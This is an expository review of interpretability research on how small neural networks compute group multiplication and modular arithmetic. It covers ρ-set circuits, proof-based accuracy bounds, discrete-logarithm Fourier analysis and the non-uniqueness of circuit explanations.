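The coset account does not explain why a network learns the particular numbers it does, such as the five left values of the neuron that tests whether 1 goes to 5. To find the rule behind these numbers, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, with the same design and width as in the earlier studies, and examined which mixture of matrix entries each neuron uses. They found that the neurons are built around small sets of vectors that the matrices of an irrep shuffle among themselves. They call such a set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation.

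### Sets of vectors that a group permutes

The triangle that represented S3 gives an easy example. The arrows from its centre to its corners are the vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Each of the six matrices sends every corner to a corner, so these three vectors are a ρ-set for the two-dimensional irrep.

The bottom-left entry of each matrix is the height of the point to which the matrix moves corner 1. One can read this entry as part of an irrep or as a label for where corner 1 goes, and with a ρ-set, both readings follow from the same fact.

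The permutation matrices of S5 shuffle five coordinate unit vectors. Removing each one's component along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) leaves five vectors, such as (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), in the space of the standard irrep. They have equal length and are evenly spaced. A permutation that sends object 1 to place 3 moves the first vector to the third.

Wu and colleagues also recovered sets of vectors from the weights of networks trained on other groups. The vectors from a network trained on S4 are the corners of a tetrahedron, and those from a network trained on A5 are the corners of an icosahedron.

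### What each neuron does

Take any two vectors v and v′ from the set. The neuron for this pair has the weights

- left: l(a) = v · ρ(a)p
- right: r(b) = −p · ρ(b)v′
- output: u(c) = −v · ρ(c)v′

up to an overall scale. The dot is the ordinary dot product, ρ(a) is the matrix of a, and p is a vector that all the neurons of the irrep share. There is one neuron for every ordered pair, so a set of five vectors needs 25. (Trained networks often use several neurons for a pair, but their combined strength is the same for every pair.)

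For the standard irrep of S5, p amounts to five numbers p₁ to p₅ that add up to zero. The input to the neuron for vectors i and j is pₖ − pₗ, where a sends k to i and b sends j to l. If p₁ to p₅ are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, with i = 5 and j = 1, this gives the table shown earlier for the neuron that tests whether 1 goes to 5. The output weight is −0.8 for answers that send j to i and 0.2 for all others.

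So each neuron is one of Stander and colleagues' coset tests. The new parts are that all 25 tests use the same five numbers and that the output weights are fixed as well.

Wu and colleagues found this structure from the weights alone. For each neuron, they fitted three 4 × 4 matrices of coefficients that say how the left, right and output weights mix the entries of ρ. They then made four observations:

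1. The output matrix is close to the product of the right and left matrices. They guessed this from modular addition, where a neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases.
2. Each matrix has rank one, so it is a column vector times a row vector.
3. One of these vectors, p, is the same for the left and right weights and for every neuron of the irrep.
4. The remaining vectors fall into tight clusters, and multiplying the centre of one cluster by any ρ(g) gives the centre of another.

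### Why the right answer wins

Adding up the neurons for all pairs gives the score of an answer c:

score(c) = −Σ [v · ρ(c)v′] · ReLU[v · ρ(a)p − p · ρ(b)v′].

The matrices of ρ are rotations and reflections, so one can move ρ(a) to the other side of a dot product by replacing it with ρ(a⁻¹). The ReLU's input is then p · (ρ(a⁻¹)v − ρ(b)v′). Write w for ρ(a⁻¹)v and w′ for ρ(b)v′. Because the matrices only shuffle the set, w and w′ run through the same vectors as v and v′, in a different order. Substituting them into the output weight gives

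score(c) = −Σ [w · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)w′] · ReLU[p · (w − w′)].

The inputs no longer appear inside the ReLU, and the score depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Wu and colleagues call such a function bi-equivariant because it respects the group's symmetry in each of its two inputs.

It remains to show that the identity gets the highest score. For the five vectors of S5, write d for a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The sum then simplifies to a constant minus a penalty:

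score(c) = K − Σₖ ReLU(p_d(k) − pₖ).

Here k runs over the five objects and d(k) is where d sends k. For the right answer, d moves nothing, so every difference is zero and there is no penalty. Any other d shuffles the five numbers, but the differences still add up to zero. So if the five numbers are all different, at least one difference is positive and the wrong answer loses points. The table shows some scores for the numbers 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, where K is 4.

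| What d does | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (right answer) | 0 | 4 |
| Swaps 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Swaps 1 and 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reverses the order of all five | 6 | −2 |

The margin is the smallest gap between any two of the five numbers, and it determines which left values are good. The formula also shows how a network can work with one neuron per test, although each neuron is inactive for half of the mismatches. The differences must add up to zero, so a wrong answer always triggers at least one test that counts against it.

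GCR predicts different scores, because the character of the standard irrep lowers the score by the same two points for every swap, whereas in this example a swap can lower it by anything from one point to four. The character explains only 53 percent of the variance in the example's scores, which may be part of the reason characters explained only about half of the logits in many of Chughtai and colleagues' networks.

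It cannot be the full explanation, though. The best possible choice of five numbers raises the figure to only about 57 percent, but in the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, the standard character explained 79 percent of the variance that the sign irrep left over. That network must have used more than one vector p, or a larger set.

The sign irrep needs only two neurons and the bias. If x and y are the signs of a and b, the neurons and the bias together give

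sgn(c) · (1 − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)) = sgn(c) · xy.

The term sgn(c) on its own depends on neither input, so the bias can supply it.

### How the two earlier findings fit together

Chughtai and colleagues found irrep sparsity, and Stander and colleagues found coset concentration. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of weights has both properties exactly when it is what they call a projected ρ-set, a list of the form p · ρ(g)v where some element other than the identity leaves v in place.

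One direction of the proof is short. The list of values p · ρ(g)v, one for each group element g, is a linear combination of the matrix entries of one irrep. If H is the subgroup that fixes v, then ρ(gh)v = ρ(g)v for every h in H, so the list is constant on each coset gH.

For the other direction, take a list that is constant on the left cosets of H, and make one coordinate axis for each coset. The group permutes these axes, as S5 permutes five objects. An element g moves the axis of H to the axis of gH, and the list's value at g is the dot product of that axis with a fixed vector. The space spanned by the axes splits into irreps, and the list splits into a sum with one term for each. If the list contains only one irrep, only that irrep's term remains. Projecting the axis of H onto that irrep's part of the space gives the vector v, which every element of H leaves in place.

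Neither property is enough alone:

- The character of the standard irrep is a mixture of that irrep's entries, so it is irrep-sparse. But it reaches 4 only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on a coset that contains the identity and anything else.
- The list that is 1 for the 12 permutations that keep the pair {1, 2} together, and 0 for all others, is constant on cosets. It mixes three irreps: the trivial one, the standard one and a five-dimensional one.

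For any single list of weights, then, a projected ρ-set adds nothing to the two earlier findings combined. It does add relations between the lists: the output weights follow from the input weights, the neurons share p, and every pair of vectors has a corresponding neuron. The earlier teams did not report these relations, and deriving the right answer requires all of them.

### Which irreps networks learn

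A circuit needs more neurons when its set of vectors is larger, which could explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign. The smallest set for the standard irrep has 5 vectors. In the product, odd permutations also reverse the vectors, so the smallest set has 10.

| Irrep of S5 | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
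| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| One five-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 10 | 100 |
| Other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional irrep | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that ordering the irreps by set size gives the same order as ranking them by how often the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned them. One of their tables gives 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep, but another lists a subgroup whose permutation representation on its ten cosets contains that irrep, so 10 is right. Twelve vectors would also take 144 neurons, more than the 128 the networks had. The networks never learned the six-dimensional irrep, which would need 400 neurons.

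The explanation fits well, but it accounts for frequencies that were already published. A stronger test would be to vary the network's width and see whether the irreps with large sets become more common.

Two theories from 2026 give other reasons why networks prefer some irreps. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports that wide networks that square their inputs learn the higher-dimensional irreps of S4 more often. It attributes this to the random initial weights, which contain more of these irreps and so give them a head start. *Sequential Group Composition* predicts that networks starting from almost zero weights prefer low-dimensional irreps instead, but finds the effect slight when there are only two inputs. Both theories base the preference on an irrep's dimension, so they cannot explain why a network would prefer one four-dimensional irrep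 of S5 to the other, whereas set size can.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

It is hard to judge how well an account fits a network's weights, because every account leaves something unexplained. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test. They use the account to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and judge the account by how high the bound is and how little computation the proof takes.

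"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" used explanations of how networks work to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Their true average accuracy was 99.9 percent, but running all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of this explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 percent with about 2²⁵ operations. A proof that used all of it needed only 2²¹ operations but guaranteed 70.2 percent.

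Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of writing the proof. Shorter proofs went with more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher when the network matched the explanation more closely.

Researchers running an ordinary ablation replace the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages, while a proof has to assume that those parts take whatever values would hurt the network most. The worst-case assumption makes a good result more convincing, but small errors can add up across several matrices in a row and make the bound useless.

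Wu and colleagues wrote a program, the verifier, that does the same for group multiplication. It receives the trained weights and a description that labels each neuron with an irrep and its vectors. It then works in four steps:

1. It checks that the matrices really do shuffle the claimed sets and that the neurons of each set share one p. It then builds an idealized network whose weights follow the formulas exactly.
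2. It computes the idealized network's margin. The idealized scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs and running one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, it computes an upper limit on how much of the right answer's lead could vanish between the idealized network and the real one. The limit comes from the differences between the two sets of weights and from the neurons' outputs.
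4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the margin is 10. If the limit for some pair is 6, the right answer must still lead by at least 4 in the real network, so the pair counts. If the limit is 13, the pair doesn't count, although the network may well get it right.

The third step reduces the computation. Trying every input requires computing 120 logits for each pair, while the verifier computes only the correct answer's logit and bounds the others with a general inequality. Its work therefore grows with the square of the group's size rather than the cube.

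### Why a wrong explanation cannot raise the bound

The verifier produces a true lower bound on accuracy even if the description is false. It uses the description only to choose an idealized network, then uses the real weights to measure how far that network is from the real one. A false description produces an idealized network far from the real one, so the limits in step 3 are large and few pairs count. A bare claim that the accuracy is 100 percent gives the verifier nothing it can use.

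Wu and colleagues generated the descriptions automatically. The step that groups vectors into clusters was unreliable, so they ran it several times on each network and kept the description with the best bound. Keeping the best of several runs would bias most kinds of measurement, but here every run gives a valid bound, and the highest one is the most informative. They do not count the time spent finding the description as part of the proof.

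### The results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for the coset account, so they could compare three methods on the same 100 networks.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not reported separately |

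Few networks had a bound near the average of 50.4 percent. The bound was close to 100 percent for about half the networks, including 45 where it was at least 95 percent, and zero for most of the rest. The 55 networks that fit the account had an average bound of 91.7 percent. They make up practically all of the overall average (55 × 91.7 ≈ 100 × 50.4), so the bounds for the other 45 networks were about zero.

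Wu and colleagues decided which networks fit the account by inspecting them, starting with those whose bounds were poor. The 91.7 percent therefore shows how well the proof works when the account is right. The 50.4 percent is the better measure of how much of the whole sample they understand.

In every network that fit the account, replacing all the weights with their idealized values lowered the loss. This also supports the account, and it suggests that the differences between the real and idealized weights were mostly noise.

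The guarantees do not extend to the loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as on whether it is right. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt the proof in two ways, but neither gave a meaningful bound.

### The networks that do not fit

In some of the remaining networks, the vector p differs from neuron to neuron. The derivation then fails at the change of variables, because p depends on which pair (v, v′) a neuron stands for, so the inputs a and b no longer drop out. These networks have higher loss and larger weights than the others, and their vectors p all lie in a two-dimensional plane. Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a poor solution.

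In other networks, some pairs of vectors have no neuron. In the formula for S5, just one neuron penalizes a wrong answer that differs from the right one by a swap of two objects with neighbouring values of p. Without that neuron, the two answers tie for some inputs. The sign irrep could still separate them, so a network with gaps in its standard circuit can still be accurate. But its margin then varies between pairs of inputs, so checking one pair is no longer enough. Wu and colleagues speculate that such networks approximate the sum over pairs of vectors in the way Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral.

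Missing pairs are more common in groups whose sets are large compared with the group. The account failed to fit 48 of 100 networks trained on S4, the group it suits best, and 78 of 100 trained on A5.

All 100 S5 networks had both irrep sparsity and coset concentration, so they would have counted as explained by the standards of the two earlier papers. Wu and colleagues noticed the gap only because they tried to write a proof and failed.

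### What interventions can confirm

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on 128 networks trained on addition mod 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks cannot use cosets in the strict sense.

| Change | Accuracy, mod 53 | Loss, mod 53 | Accuracy, S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 | 99.99% |
| Swap the two embedding tables | 3.85% | 4.15 | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 99.69% | 0.0663 | 100% |
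| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Reverse the right sign only | 0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 | 100% |
| Add noise centred on 0, size 0.1 | 99.51% | 0.0752 | 99.99% |
| Add noise centred on 0, size 1 | 76.90% | 0.829 | 97.8% |
| Add noise centred on 1, size 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 | 88% |
| Add noise centred on −1, size 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 | 98% |

Every change has an effect in the same direction as in S5. The losses are higher mod 53 partly because Wu and colleagues trained these networks for fewer steps. Swapping the embedding tables ruins the network even though a + b = b + a, so the effect of the same swap in S5 is not evidence about left and right cosets.

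One could defend the coset account by saying that these networks still use approximate cosets, but any cosine neuron passes that looser test, so the account would lose most of its content.

These interventions could have refuted the coset account. For example, the account would have been in doubt if reversing both signs had destroyed the S5 networks' performance. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a network with a different mechanism passes it too. An intervention supports an account only to the extent that rival accounts predict a different result, and nobody had worked out the rivals' predictions before running these.

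### How much a failed proof counts

Proofs have the opposite asymmetry. A high proven bound on accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero may only mean that the proof was poorly constructed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their own coset verifier, since turning a verbal account into a proof involves choices and they may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary.

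The coset verifier treats each test separately and assumes the mismatch for which that test's neurons fire least. In an exact ρ-set circuit for the standard irrep with one neuron per pair, every test has some mismatch for which none of its neurons fire, so the verifier would give no accuracy guarantee even for a network that is always right. The circuit works because, for every mismatch, at least one test has neurons that fire, and one needs the shared p to see this.

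On the trained networks, the coset verifier found positive margins, but the distance between the idealized and the real networks was much larger than those margins. Because the bias term alone could add a great deal to this distance, Wu and colleagues also tried networks trained without one, and the accuracy bounds were still zero. I read the zero bounds as good evidence that the coset account is incomplete, but not as evidence that the neurons do not test cosets, since they do in the networks that fit the newer account.

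GCR never received a verifier of its own, and it offers no formula for the multiplication step from which to build an idealized layer.

The proofs are only about three times faster than trying every input, and trying all 14,400 is easy anyway. They are useful here for grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares methods for judging interpretability research, recommends them because they reward accuracy and simplicity together. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to extend the approach to a tool for finding features in larger models. It identifies the main obstacle as the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand.

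### Later theory

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves part of the ρ-set structure for networks that square their inputs and are trained on the whole multiplication table. For every finite group, training almost surely gives each neuron coefficient matrices of rank one and aligns the output matrix with the product of the other two. These are the first two observations that Wu and colleagues made in ReLU networks. Experiments on a group of 21 elements with complex irreps agreed with the theorem.

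*Sequential Group Composition* goes further and describes the rank-one property as essentially equivalent to the claim about ρ-sets. I think this overstates the connection. Any vector v belongs to some ρ-set, because applying the 120 matrices of S5 to it gives a finite set that the matrices permute. But for a typical v, that set has 120 members and only the identity leaves v in place. A neuron built on such a vector would have rank-one matrices but would not be constant on any coset, and a complete circuit would need 14,400 neurons. The networks that Wu and colleagues explained use special vectors with very small sets, and the theorems do not show why training should produce them.

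## Modular multiplication read in two coordinate systems

The disputes so far concern what neurons compute, but for multiplication mod a prime, researchers disagreed about whether the weights have any simple structure at all. The answer depends on how one orders the numbers before taking a Fourier transform.

### All frequencies at once

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on many operations mod 97 and took the ordinary Fourier transform of their weights. The weights learned for addition had the usual few frequencies, while those learned for multiplication had all 48 at about equal strength, in both the embedding and the output weights, with cosines much stronger than sines.

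Furuta and colleagues also tracked the share of sine and cosine components that are at least half as strong as the strongest one. This share falls as a network learns addition, but it stayed at 1.0 throughout training on multiplication. They concluded that multiplication needs a representation of its own, but did not try to work out the algorithm. They tested deleting single frequencies only for addition and subtraction.

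### Adding exponents

The discrete logarithm turns multiplication mod a prime into addition. Take p = 7 and list the powers of 3.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once, so 3 is called a generator. The next power, 3⁶, is 1 again, and the list repeats. The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent in this list, so log 4 = 4 and log 5 = 5.

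Multiplying 4 by 5 mod 7 amounts to adding their exponents, which gives 4 + 5 = 9, or 3 mod 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, which matches 4 · 5 = 20 = 6 mod 7. Multiplication of the six nonzero numbers is therefore addition mod 6 with the numbers relabelled. The same holds for every prime p, with addition mod p − 1, because every prime has a generator. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers either leave it out or treat it separately.

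A network can multiply by running the Clock on the exponents. Modulo 7, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so with 60° for each step in the exponent, 4 sits at 240° and 5 at 300°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 6.

### Why one wave looks like all of them

Suppose a network stores one wave in the logarithm, cos(60° · log a). For a = 1 to 6, its values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which look irregular in that order. The table shows the ordinary Fourier transform mod 7 of this wave and its partner, sin(60° · log a), with both waves set to 0 at a = 0.

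| Ordinary frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power from the cosine wave | 1.05 | 2.57 | 6.89 |
| Power from the sine wave | 5.95 | 4.43 | 0.11 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The total is p at every ordinary frequency, for any prime p and any frequency in the logarithm (a standard fact about Gauss sums). So an embedding that contains a single circle in the logarithm, with its sine and cosine equally strong, has a flat ordinary spectrum. The simplest possible multiplication circuit would produce such a spectrum.

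The cosine bias has a similar explanation. The logarithms of a and −a differ by (p − 1)/2, which is half a turn at frequency 1. At an even frequency in the logarithm, a and −a therefore land on the same point, so the wave is symmetric and its ordinary transform contains only cosines, while at an odd frequency the transform contains only sines. The networks of Furuta and colleagues would show a cosine bias if they relied mostly on even frequencies. They could not use only even frequencies, because then they could not distinguish a from −a.

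### The same weights in both orders

*The Discrete-Log Clock* compares the two orders on one set of weights. The network is a one-layer transformer trained on 30 percent of the 12,544 products of nonzero numbers mod 113, with the settings Nanda and colleagues used for addition. It memorized its training pairs by epoch 500 and generalized between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, reaching 100 percent accuracy.

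| Measurement | Integer order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum (0 is flat, 1 is fully concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies in the embedding | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its top frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

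(The integer-order transform runs over the 112 nonzero numbers, so its frequencies are not quite those of addition mod 113.)

With 3 as the generator, the four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Only 47 is odd, so it is the only one that separates a from −a. If all four have equal weight, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores about 3.1.

The relabelling also changes which subgroups are available for a coset explanation. Addition mod 113 has no useful subgroups, but multiplication on the 112 nonzero numbers has many, because 112 = 16 · 7. Frequency 56 puts these numbers on two points, one for the squares and one for the non-squares. Frequency 8 puts them on 14 points, with eight numbers at each. In both cases, the numbers at each point form an exact coset.

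This comparison is based on a single network. Follow-up runs produced four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes between 59 and 113. When the prime was 113 and the random seed varied, about 80 percent of the networks showed the mechanism, and the rest are unexplained. The paper reports no ablations or other interventions.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the name. The neurons' activity forms diagonal stripes when both inputs are in logarithm order, so it varies with log a + log b. The neurons of a Pizza network would show such stripes too. The paper runs none of the tests that separate the Clock from the Pizza, so the dispute between them also applies in logarithm coordinates.

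### Earlier uses of the logarithm

*The Discrete-Log Clock* mistakenly presents *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) as a second example of the dense reading. In the 2024 paper, Doshi, He, Das and Gromov extended Gromov's hand-written weights for addition to multiplication by replacing each number with its discrete logarithm and giving zero its own neuron. They then trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on products mod 97 and found periodic neurons after reordering its weights by the logarithm.

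The same four researchers also used these coordinates on transformers. In *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), they trained networks to infer a rule of the form ax + by mod 29 from examples, then plotted the output of one attention head along its two main directions. When they labelled each number by its logarithm, the points formed circles arranged in a larger circle, with zero in the middle.

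In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic mod 61 in small networks and in kernel machines, which predict from similarities between examples and have no layers. For each model, they computed a matrix showing which pairs of input numbers the model relates. For addition, the matrix was striped because each entry depended only on the difference between the two numbers. For multiplication, they saw no pattern until they sorted the rows and columns by discrete logarithm, which revealed the same stripes.

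They also tested whether this structure helps. They passed the inputs through a random matrix with stripes in logarithm order, then trained a network on 17.5 percent of the pairs. It reached 100 percent accuracy within several hundred epochs, while a network with ordinary inputs had not after 3,000. This experiment, the closest to an intervention on this question, shows that the logarithm makes the task easier to learn, but not that a network trained on ordinary inputs uses it.

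By mid-2024, two groups knew that trained networks look periodic in the discrete logarithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* added a direct comparison of the two coordinate systems on one transformer.

### Clues to a better basis

Chughtai and colleagues had already proposed in 2023 that a network trained on a group's operation uses that group's irreducible representations. For multiplication mod p, these are waves in the discrete logarithm.

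An analyst who did not know this could still have found a clue in the weights. Reordering the rows of a matrix does not change its rank, the number of independent directions its rows span. If an embedding used 56 frequencies independently, its rows would span about 112 directions. The embedding in *The Discrete-Log Clock* has an effective rank of 10.3, and its four frequencies account for seven of those directions. A flat spectrum with a low rank means that the frequencies vary together in fixed proportions, so some other basis must describe the weights more compactly. The analyst can't tell from the rank which basis that is.

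Furuta and colleagues also froze parts of a network trained on one operation and retrained the rest on another. Frozen attention and neuron layers from an addition network sped up learning of multiplication, and the reverse also held. Frozen embeddings did not transfer between the two operations, even with 90 percent of the pairs used for training. The researchers inferred that multiplication needs its own embedding but might share an algorithm with addition, which is close to the later account.

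Discrete logarithms explain this pattern. The middle layers work with points on circles, and only the embedding and the output weights determine which number sits at which point. A new embedding can therefore place the numbers by their logarithms and leave the middle layers unchanged. However, a failed transfer is poor evidence of a different algorithm, because the middle layers of a subtraction network failed to transfer even to a new network learning subtraction.

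Learning speed is weaker evidence that multiplication doesn't require a far more complicated procedure than addition. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), transformers learned multiplication mod 97 in about 69% of the time they needed for addition.

### Tasks with no single logarithm

Matching the basis to the task works less well when the task is not a group operation. In multiplication mod 15, for example, 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 both equal 12, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone and no logarithm covers all the numbers.

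Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied a transformer trained on products mod 165, which is 3 · 5 · 11. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Each class is a group under multiplication with its own identity element, although the full set of numbers is not a group. Mod 15, for example, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form such a class, with 6 as the identity.

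Within each class, a few frequencies again dominated the embedding. For the numbers that share no factor with 165, eight of 79 frequencies held 97 percent of the energy. Chen and colleagues fitted the logits for each class of answers with characters of that class's group, and these fits explained between 71.2 and 99.4 percent of the variance.

The best fit is for a class with only two members, where a good fit is easy, and the worst is for the largest class. The fits also compare only candidates within the correct class, so they don't show how the network rules out the others. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational.

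Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, studied training rather than finished weights. Xu found the directions in which a transformer's attention weights changed most, shifted the weights slightly along them, and measured how strongly the network responded to each pair of inputs. For multiplication mod 97, the responses reduced to a single frequency, but only when the inputs were ordered by discrete logarithm. For a² + b², no simple set of waves could describe the responses, and products of additive and multiplicative waves explained only 16 percent of the variation. The network still learned this task well, so failing to find a sparse basis does not mean that it learned nothing regular.

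### Whether sparsity is a fair criterion

A sparse Fourier spectrum is easy to obtain if the analyst can choose the order of the inputs after seeing the weights. Any list of 112 numbers can be sorted so that it rises once and falls once, which puts most of its variation at frequency 1. Ordering by discrete logarithm avoids this problem because the task fixes the order in advance, except for the choice among the 48 generators modulo 113. Changing the generator relabels the frequencies but doesn't change how many appear in the spectrum.

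Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 60 two-layer transformers on multiplication mod 59, 97 and 113. For each neuron, Sivasankar averaged its activity over all inputs with the same answer, then scored how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency. Sivasankar computed this score with the answers in logarithm order, and used integer order and random orders as baselines, changing nothing else. In all 60 networks, the score reached a threshold of 0.50 first in logarithm order.

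But untrained networks already scored higher in logarithm order, so part of the gap does not reflect what a network has learned. At the prime 97, the top 5 percent of untrained networks scored above 0.24 in logarithm order, against 0.05 in integer order. The averaging step may create some structure in the right basis. When Sivasankar required the same rise above each order's untrained level, logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime. Its advantage is real, but smaller than a fixed threshold suggests.

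The first version of Sivasankar's paper made a mistake similar to the dense reading. It averaged activity over inputs with the same sum rather than the same product, and concluded from the late signal that the effect was specific to addition. The revised version withdraws that conclusion.

A sparse spectrum in the weights or activations also doesn't show by itself that the network uses those frequencies. Both transforms are lossless, so integer order and logarithm order describe the same weights exactly, though one description is shorter. Showing that the shorter description matches what the network uses would require two tests: removing the four frequencies from the logits and checking that accuracy collapses, then keeping only those four and checking that accuracy survives. Nanda and colleagues ran both tests for addition in 2023. None of these studies reports them for a transformer trained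 on multiplication.

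## How many explanations fit one small network

Integer order and logarithm order describe the same multiplication weights exactly. In the other disputes too, the trained weights determine every activation and logit for every input. Researchers agree on these values but disagree about how to group the neurons (by irrep or by coset test), which coordinates to use, how much detail to keep and how much mismatch to accept. Each choice leaves some freedom, so several accounts may fit one network.

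Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the model leave only one possible value for it. If the data depend only on the sum of two unknown numbers, for example, no amount of data will determine either one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, by the standards interpretability researchers already use.

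### Checking every candidate

Méloux and colleagues trained plain networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0s and 1s. They kept the networks small enough to list and check every candidate explanation, using two search strategies.

In "where-then-what", the researcher looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then works out what each piece computes. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for activations that could hold its intermediate values. The algorithm passes if changing those activations changes the output as it predicts. Sun and Toneva call these strategies bottom-up and top-down, respectively.

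Neither strategy led to a single explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarizes the findings by saying that a network could have several zero-error circuits, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal test for the same network. Méloux and colleagues also found that one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

### A network with four neurons

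A hand-made network shows how such counts arise. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is also addition mod 2, the smallest case of the addition task. The network has four ReLU neurons, P, Q, R and S, and answers 1 if its score is above ½.

| Inputs x, y | P = ReLU(x + y) | Q = ReLU(x + y − 1) | R = ReLU(x − y) | S = ReLU(y − x) | Score P − 2Q + R + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
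| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 16 subsets of the network's four neurons, six give the right answer on all four input pairs when the other neurons are deleted: PQ, RS, PQR, PQS, QRS and the whole network. Only PQ and RS contain no neuron that can be removed without causing an error. They share no neurons and work differently. PQ tests whether at least one input is 1 but not both, while RS tests whether x is 1 and y is 0, or y is 1 and x is 0.

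Researchers often break such ties by choosing the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "minimal". The strictest requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist anywhere in the network. PQ and RS both meet this requirement, because each has two neurons and no single neuron forms a faithful circuit.

Requiring a circuit to match the network's scores, and not just its answers, reduces the six circuits to one. The whole network's scores on the four inputs are 0, 2, 2 and 0, and no smaller subset reproduces all four.

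The circuit PQ can in turn have several interpretations. Suppose each neuron stands for a yes-or-no statement about the inputs, and the answer is some logical combination of the two statements. Four such accounts fit all four inputs, if one ignores the option of swapping yes and no:

- Either, not both: P stands for "at least one input is 1" and Q for "both are". The answer is 1 if P's statement is true and Q's is false.
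- Mismatch: the statements are the same, but the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is true.
- Early answer with a veto: P stands for "exactly one input is 1", which is true when P equals 1. The answer is 1 if this is true and "both are" is false.
- Early answer: P stands for "exactly one input is 1", and the answer copies it. Q does nothing.

To separate them, take P's value from one input and Q's value from another. This produces three combinations that never occur in normal operation.

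| P, Q | Score P − 2Q | Network's answer | Either, not both | Mismatch | Early answer with a veto | Early answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If each neuron must stand for a yes-or-no statement, only "either, not both" predicts all three answers. Without that requirement, another account also predicts them. In this account, P counts the ones, Q is the carry, and the score is the count minus 2 for each carry, as when adding two binary digits by hand. It also predicts the scores −2, −1 and 2. The two accounts are compatible, because the second reduces to "either, not both" if we ignore the difference between a count of 1 and a count of 2.

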